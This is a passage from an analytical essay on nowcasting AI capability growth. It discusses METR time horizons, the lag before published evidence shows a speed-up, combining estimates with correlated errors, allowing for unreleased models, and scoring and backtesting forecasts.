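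METR never claimed that its hours would carry over to familiar work, and an estimate Naam cites suggests an expert may do such work up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for that speed would leave a gap of only three- or fourfold, which ordinary messiness could plausibly explain. But Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If so, benchmark trends overstate the pace of progress as well as its level. Google DeepMind has published its success rates for only one period, so we can't tell whether the gap is widening there too.

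OpenAI's own data support him at one level of reliability and contradict him at another. *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the agents' estimated success rates on research tasks of two lengths. The last two rows of the table come from applying METR's time-horizon formula to those rates, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
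| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% time horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is only slightly slower than METR's doubling time of 131 days, and it was measured on real work. The 80% time horizon barely changed. The agents became much more likely to finish long tasks but remained unreliable on short ones, so users would have noticed a lot of progress if they could retry failed tasks but little if they needed reliability. The 80% figures are rough because they extrapolate from tasks on which the agents usually failed, though October's happens to match Naam's.

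This is the best reply to Naam because the pace is close to the benchmark trend even if his evidence about the level of performance is right. But neither set of figures comes from a fixed set of tasks. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so a change in the mix of work could move the average even if the agents stayed the same. Researchers probably gave better agents harder jobs, which would hide some of the progress, but they may also have learned which jobs to keep for themselves, which would exaggerate it.

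Naam's argument about causes is better supported. He cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out only one such input, training compute.

### How many months a change takes to show

A simple calculation gives the shortest delay to expect. Suppose that a capability index had been rising by 15 points a year, that a new leading model appears every two months, and that each score typically misses the trend by 1.5 points. The standard error of the new growth rate is then

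1.5 / √Σ(t(i) − t̄)²,

where t(i) is the release date of model i in years and t̄ is the average date. With three models over four months, the error is 6.4 points a year, just small enough to tell a doubled pace from the old one at the usual standard of two standard errors. A pace 1.3 times the old one, the low end of METR's range for Anthropic, takes six models and ten months. Both figures assume that we already know the old rate and the date of the change. In practice we have to estimate them from the same scores, and then wait for someone to publish the result.

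The actual delays have been longer:

| Evidence | Change began | Published | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons, first hint | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 |
| METR's time horizons, larger task suite | October 2024 | January 2026 | 15 |
| Epoch AI's break in the ECI | April 2024 | November 2025 or later | at least 19 |
| Epoch AI's test of four measures | September 2024 | April 2026 | 19 |
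| METR's assessment of Anthropic | October 2025 | November 2026 | 13 |
| OpenAI's loss | February 2026 | November 2026 | 9 |

The dates in the second column are estimates too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the break in the ECI to April 2024 and the one in METR's time horizons to October 2024. But it links both breaks to reasoning models, the first of which appeared in September 2024. Counting from September would shorten the ECI's delay to 14 months.

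*METR Time Horizons* recounts that METR's original report mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024, based on only six data points, and that a later update confirmed it. Someone who had adopted the faster rate in March 2025 would have been right. But a rule of acting on six data points would also have produced false alarms, and nobody has counted how many.

Noise explains little of the nine-month delay for OpenAI's loss. OpenAI could measure each model's loss as soon as pretraining finished, and the fall was large compared with anything in the previous three years, so its researchers probably recognised the change by the summer. Anthropic's staff also had the AECI scores of each internal model long before METR's report. Unless companies publish such figures sooner, a change of pace that began in the summer of 2026 may not be clear to outsiders until the second half of 2027.

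## How can the evidence be combined into one estimate, and its errors measured?

An analyst who needs a current figure usually has several estimates of it, none very reliable. The example below combines two, using invented numbers.

Suppose we want the 50% time horizon of the best public model, and METR hasn't measured it yet. Extending METR's trend to today gives 24 hours, with a standard error of 0.8 doublings. A bridge estimate from the model's benchmark scores gives 40 hours, with a standard error of 1.2 doublings. We measure errors in doublings because time horizons grow exponentially. An error of one doubling means the estimate is twice or half the true value.

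Errors of this size are plausible. METR's usual error bars imply a measurement error of about 0.5 doublings, and uncertainty about progress since the last measurement might add 0.6. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is about 0.8 doublings. An error of 1.2 doublings is a factor of 2.3, which is deliberately wider than the factor of 1.6 by which the few past bridge estimates typically missed.

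The standard method weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, so a source with half the error gets four times the weight. If x₁ and x₂ are the base-2 logarithms of the two estimates, and s₁ and s₂ are their errors, then

combined estimate = (x₁/s₁² + x₂/s₂²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

combined error = 1 / √(1/s₁² + 1/s₂²).

The trend gets 69% of the weight and the bridge estimate 31%. The combined estimate is about 28 hours, with an error of 0.67 doublings. The 90% range is about 13 to 60 hours, which extends 1.645 times that error, or 1.1 doublings, in each direction.

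The formula gives the same error of 0.67 however far apart the two estimates are. If the bridge estimate were 400 hours, the combined estimate would be 57 hours with a range of 27 to 122, which excludes both original estimates. A gap that large probably means one source is wrong in a way its stated error doesn't reflect. Finding out which one would be better than averaging the two.

### When sources share errors

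The calculation also assumes that the two errors are independent. If they have a correlation of r, the smallest error we can reach is

combined error = √( s₁²s₂²(1 − r²) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁s₂) ).

| Evidence used | Estimate | Error in doublings | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend only | 24 hours | 0.80 | 10 to 60 hours |
| Bridge estimate only | 40 hours | 1.20 | 10 to 157 hours |
| Both, independent errors | 28 hours | 0.67 | 13 to 60 hours |
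| Both, correlation of 0.5 | 26 hours | 0.79 | 11 to 63 hours |

If the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, adding the bridge estimate makes the trend estimate almost no more accurate. An analyst who wrongly assumed the errors were independent would still publish the range of 13 to 60 hours, but that range would contain the true value only about 83% of the time. At a correlation of two-thirds, the best weight for the bridge estimate is zero.

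For AI, a correlation of 0.5 or more between the estimates' errors is plausible. An analyst takes the trend from METR's time horizons and also fits the bridge line to them, so if METR overestimates how long its longest tasks take people, both estimates will be too high. The time horizon is also one of the benchmarks in the ECI, so it can affect the capability score that goes into the bridge. Even benchmarks with no tasks in common often test similar skills, like the programming and mathematics tests behind Epoch AI's evidence of a speed-up. An analyst who uses several of them to judge AI's general ability will probably repeat the same mistake.

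We could estimate the correlation from the two methods' past errors on the same models if we had more cases. If six pairs of errors showed a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for the true correlation would run from about −0.5 to 0.9. It is safer to assume a substantial correlation and see how much that changes the answer.

An imprecise source with different faults may therefore reduce the combined error more than another benchmark would. For example, adding a third, independent estimate with an error of 2 doublings would lower the combined error from 0.79 to 0.73 doublings, a bigger improvement than the much more precise bridge estimate made.

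### Revenue, staff surveys and code

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, looked for such sources in 2026. Its model predicts when a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, the model still relied on METR's time horizons. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* lists METR's larger task suite and three newly measured models among the reasons Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028.

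In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complain that nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough to replace software engineers, or whether any would. By August they had added two inputs, revenue and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers), and they gave uplift the most weight.

Revenue shows what customers will pay for, which no benchmark does, and companies have to count it anyway. In the August model, a leading company's revenue grows tenfold for every 15 ECI points. By that rule, a doubling of revenue would indicate a gain of 4.5 points, or about four months of progress at the public frontier's recent pace. But any two steadily rising series will fit a rule like this, even if changes in one don't track changes in the other. The forecasters expected revenue growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold a year. At sixfold,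 the rule would show capabilities rising by under 12 points a year instead of 15, even if they were still rising at the same pace. Revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips a company sets aside for customers. Todd found that growth in the industry's total revenue depends on the mix of companies too.

Staff surveys measure the speed of research more directly, but the answers depend heavily on the question. METR (2026) asked people how AI had changed their work. The median answers were that they worked three times as fast but that the value of their work had risen only 1.4- to 2-fold. In spring 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that AI made them about four times as productive. On one literal reading, this means AI helped the company as much as if its technical staff could do four hours' work in every hour. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees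 4x more productive* treats that reading as very unlikely to be true.

METR has repeatedly discounted such figures. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. The twelvefold gain that employees reported in October came from informal Slack polls. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort, and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

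A randomised experiment should settle how much AI speeds up developers, but such experiments have become hard to run. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers thought that AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about as much. When METR (2026) tried again, more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the result is probably too low. Kokotajlo estimated that coding uplift in August was 2x. He treated METR's lowest figure, 1.04x, as a rough lower bound, and he also had the survey's figure of 4x, which was probably too high.

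The August update uses surveys mainly to estimate growth. It argues that employees' exaggeration affects growth estimates less, as long as the exaggeration doesn't increase. Anthropic's survey figures rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. This calculation is very sensitive to the first figure. The doubling time would be 1.4 months if the true starting value were 1.1 and 2.7 months if it were 1.5, and few employees could tell those starting values apart. Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

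Code is easier to count than productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the code its engineers contributed per day in the second quarter of 2026 at eight times the earlier level, and calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what it might mean for research, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives

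gain in a researcher's output = (growth in code)^β.

With β at one half, eight times as much code makes a researcher 2.8 times as productive. Research speeds up by less than that because it also needs computing power. One estimate that Kwa cites raises the gain in labour to the power of 0.55, which gives a 1.8-fold speed-up. AI also tends to write longer code for the same job. In METR's early trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for this with Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83 reduces the speed-up to 1.5. The choice of β matters even more, since values from 0.3 to 0.7 give speed-ups from 1.4 to 2.2 before any correction for longer code.

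Epoch AI measured contributions to OpenAI's public Codex repository by asking AI models how long each would take an experienced engineer without AI, rather than by counting lines of code. By these estimates, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built it differently.

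In August, methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for replacing the engineers, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. But the same three people chose the inputs to all three methods and ran them through one model, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had reached it.

### Allowing for unreleased models

In the worked example, the range of 13 to 60 hours covers only public models. An estimate of the whole frontier needs an additional upward allowance, because unreleased models can only raise the maximum.

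Suppose the best unreleased model's lead over the best public one follows an exponential distribution with a mean of three months, or 0.7 doublings at METR's pace of one doubling every 131 days. The lead is then usually shorter than three months, but has a 5% chance of being more than nine. Adding this lead to the public estimate gives a median of about 43 hours and a 90% range of 17 to 150 hours. The addition raises the top of the range about 2.5-fold and the bottom by only a third.

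The three-month figure is a guess, and developers' public statements don't establish how long the lead is either. METR compared Anthropic's August risk report with private data and concluded that the public version understated how much the company's progress was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

An analyst should publish two figures: 28 hours for public models, and 43 hours with the allowance for unreleased ones. METR may soon measure the public model and show whether 28 hours was about right, but a figure for the unreleased model may never be published. If the analyst published only the 43-hour figure, an underestimate for public models and an oversized allowance could cancel out unnoticed. Publishing both also lets readers who know more about unreleased models replace the allowance without redoing the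 rest of the estimate.

### Which AI data can support a nowcast?

The nowcasting methods used in economics and epidemiology depend on five conditions: many repeated events, stable delays, a true value that eventually becomes known, measurement methods that don't change, and reporters with no stake in the result. AI data meet some of these conditions much better than others.

Counts provide the most repeated observations, though not by much. The conflict database that Razakason and colleagues studied gains hundreds of events a week. By contrast, the AI Incident Database recorded about three deepfake incidents a month over the period that Abraham and colleagues examined, and Epoch AI knows of only 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. Capability levels provide the fewest repeated observations, because a new leading model may appear only every couple of months.

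Analysts can correct for long delays, but only if they understand what causes them. Razakason and colleagues found that riots in Sudan were most likely to enter the database soon after they happened, while riots in Cameroon became more likely to enter it as the weeks passed. Using Sudan's delays to correct Cameroon's counts would give the wrong answer. Delays in METR's results may similarly differ by company. The two Gemini models in its log had delays of 55 and 77 days, and no Claude model had a delay of more than 31 days, but the log has too few models to estimate delays separately for each company.

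Delays in model counts are also harder to estimate because Epoch AI adds some older models in batches after searching the literature. Razakason and colleagues had to remove such batches from the conflict data, where many old events for one country sometimes arrived on a single day. Otherwise the estimated delays would have included events from years earlier that nobody had tried to report on time.

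Counts of reported incidents and chip companies' audited sales eventually reach final values. The number of models above a compute threshold does so only to the extent that developers disclose their compute. A capability level has no final value. METR has estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 138, 214 and 203 minutes, and another task suite could change the estimate again.

Capability measures also keep changing. In 2026, METR changed its tasks twice and Epoch AI changed how it fits the ECI. A count of models above 10^25 FLOP is a more stable measure, apart from the question of how much post-training to include.

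Listed chip companies have a legal duty to publish accurate accounts. Journalists who cover an incident usually have little to gain from the total number of incidents, but they follow public attention, which is why news-based data missed most self-driving collisions. Developers have an interest in which of their test results become public. A delay correction is therefore reasonable for incidents within one category and for models whose compute will eventually become known. The same formulas will also produce an interval for a capability level, but we would have to check separately whether that interval is meaningful.

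### Scoring an estimate that no final figure will settle

We can check the method by testing how well it predicts figures published later. The analyst has to save every estimate on the day it is made, with its interval and a copy of the data behind it, including version numbers. Before the result arrives, the analyst also has to write down which later figure will count as the outcome, for example "METR's first published 50% time horizon for this model, on whatever tasks METR is using that day." This rule should also specify what happens if no result appears within, say, six months, because dropping those cases would leave only the models that testers found easy to measure.

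The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, shows what happens without such a rule. It predicted that AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, by August 2025. In October, the forum post *Checking in on AI-2027* called the prediction remarkably accurate because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached about 62% at the end of September. But that score was on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test. One commenter estimated the best score on the original at about 56% and called the prediction a huge miss. The post's author then found a score of 70% on the corrected version, from an agent that used GPT-5 with ten attempts. Neither version is consistently easier, since moving to the corrected one raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 28% to 36% but lowered that of OpenAI's Operator from 38% to 31%.

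Combining many predictions into one grade also requires a rule. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had progressed at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace when they averaged over categories of prediction, and 75% to 84% when they averaged over individual predictions. They preferred the lower figures and gave a headline estimate of about 65%. By July, new data had raised that estimate to about 75%.

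An error means little until we know how well a simple rule would have done. For AI, a good one is the last published value plus the trend. In early February 2026, METR's record was GPT-5.2's time horizon of 5.9 hours. Adding METR's trend up to each release date gives 7.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and 8.5 hours for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Compared with METR's corrected figures, these estimates are off by a typical factor of 1.4. The forum author's bridge estimates for the same three models, which took far more work, were off by a factor of 1.5. We can express the comparison as a skill score:

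skill = 1 − (method's mean squared error / simple rule's mean squared error).

A perfect method scores 1, and a method that only matches the simple rule scores 0. The bridge estimates score about −0.5. All of the shortfall comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and without it the bridge estimates would slightly beat the simple rule. The score is therefore no reason to abandon them, but it is a reason to report the simple rule's error next to the method's own.

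The intervals can be tested by their coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them, but this takes many cases. Even if a method's 90% intervals are exactly right, there is a 7% chance that three or more out of ten will miss. Coverage alone also favors overly wide intervals. A proper score avoids this because forecasters get the best expected result by stating what they actually believe. One such score for a 90% interval, where lower is better, is its width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome missed it, both measured in doublings.

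| Stated 90% interval | Score if the outcome is 30 hours | Score if the outcome is 80 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 13 to 60 hours | 2.2 | 10.5 |
| 10 to 90 hours | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 to 1,000 hours | 10.0 | 10.0 |

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that it had underestimated how much AI was speeding up progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic implies a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive distribution, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up at least that large. A 90% interval from any of the group's distributions would therefore have excluded the 1.7-fold figure.

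However, the 1.7 is itself an estimate, based on METR's finding that progress had roughly doubled in speed and its tentative guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the overall speed-up could be anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 if the data include other companies' models. If AI's share were still 80%, an overall speed-up of 1.4 would mean that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.3. The forecasters deserve credit for publishing probabilities that could so visibly be proved wrong, but how wrong they were depends on an outcome that nobody had defined in August.

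### Backtests on revised data

A new method has no track record, so its developer will usually test it on past dates. Downloading today's data and hiding everything after each date makes the method look more accurate than it is, because the remaining figures include corrections made after that date.

For example, suppose a forecaster in mid-November 2025 had predicted the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 by extending a line through o3 and GPT-5. METR's figures for those two models were then 94 and 138 minutes, which would have given a prediction of about 200 minutes. METR's first result for Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes, so the prediction would have been 31% too low. In January, METR's larger suite changed the figures for o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 to 121, 214 and 320 minutes. A backtest on those numbers gives a prediction of about 371 minutes, which is only 16% too high. The error is smaller because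 of the revision to GPT-5's time horizon, which the forecaster couldn't have used in November.

Revisions also change the trend a nowcaster would have extended. According to METR, the larger suite shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Over six months, the old rate implies 3.2-fold growth and the new one 4.1-fold.

Epoch AI's test of eight growth curves has this weakness, because it used the January 2026 version of METR's time horizons even though its first predictions start from January 2024. This probably had little effect on its conclusion, because every curve used the same revised data and Epoch AI chose its main measure, the error over the next six months, before comparing them. But someone making the same predictions at the time would probably have made larger errors than the test shows. Measuring how much larger would require copies of METR's figures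 as they stood on each date.
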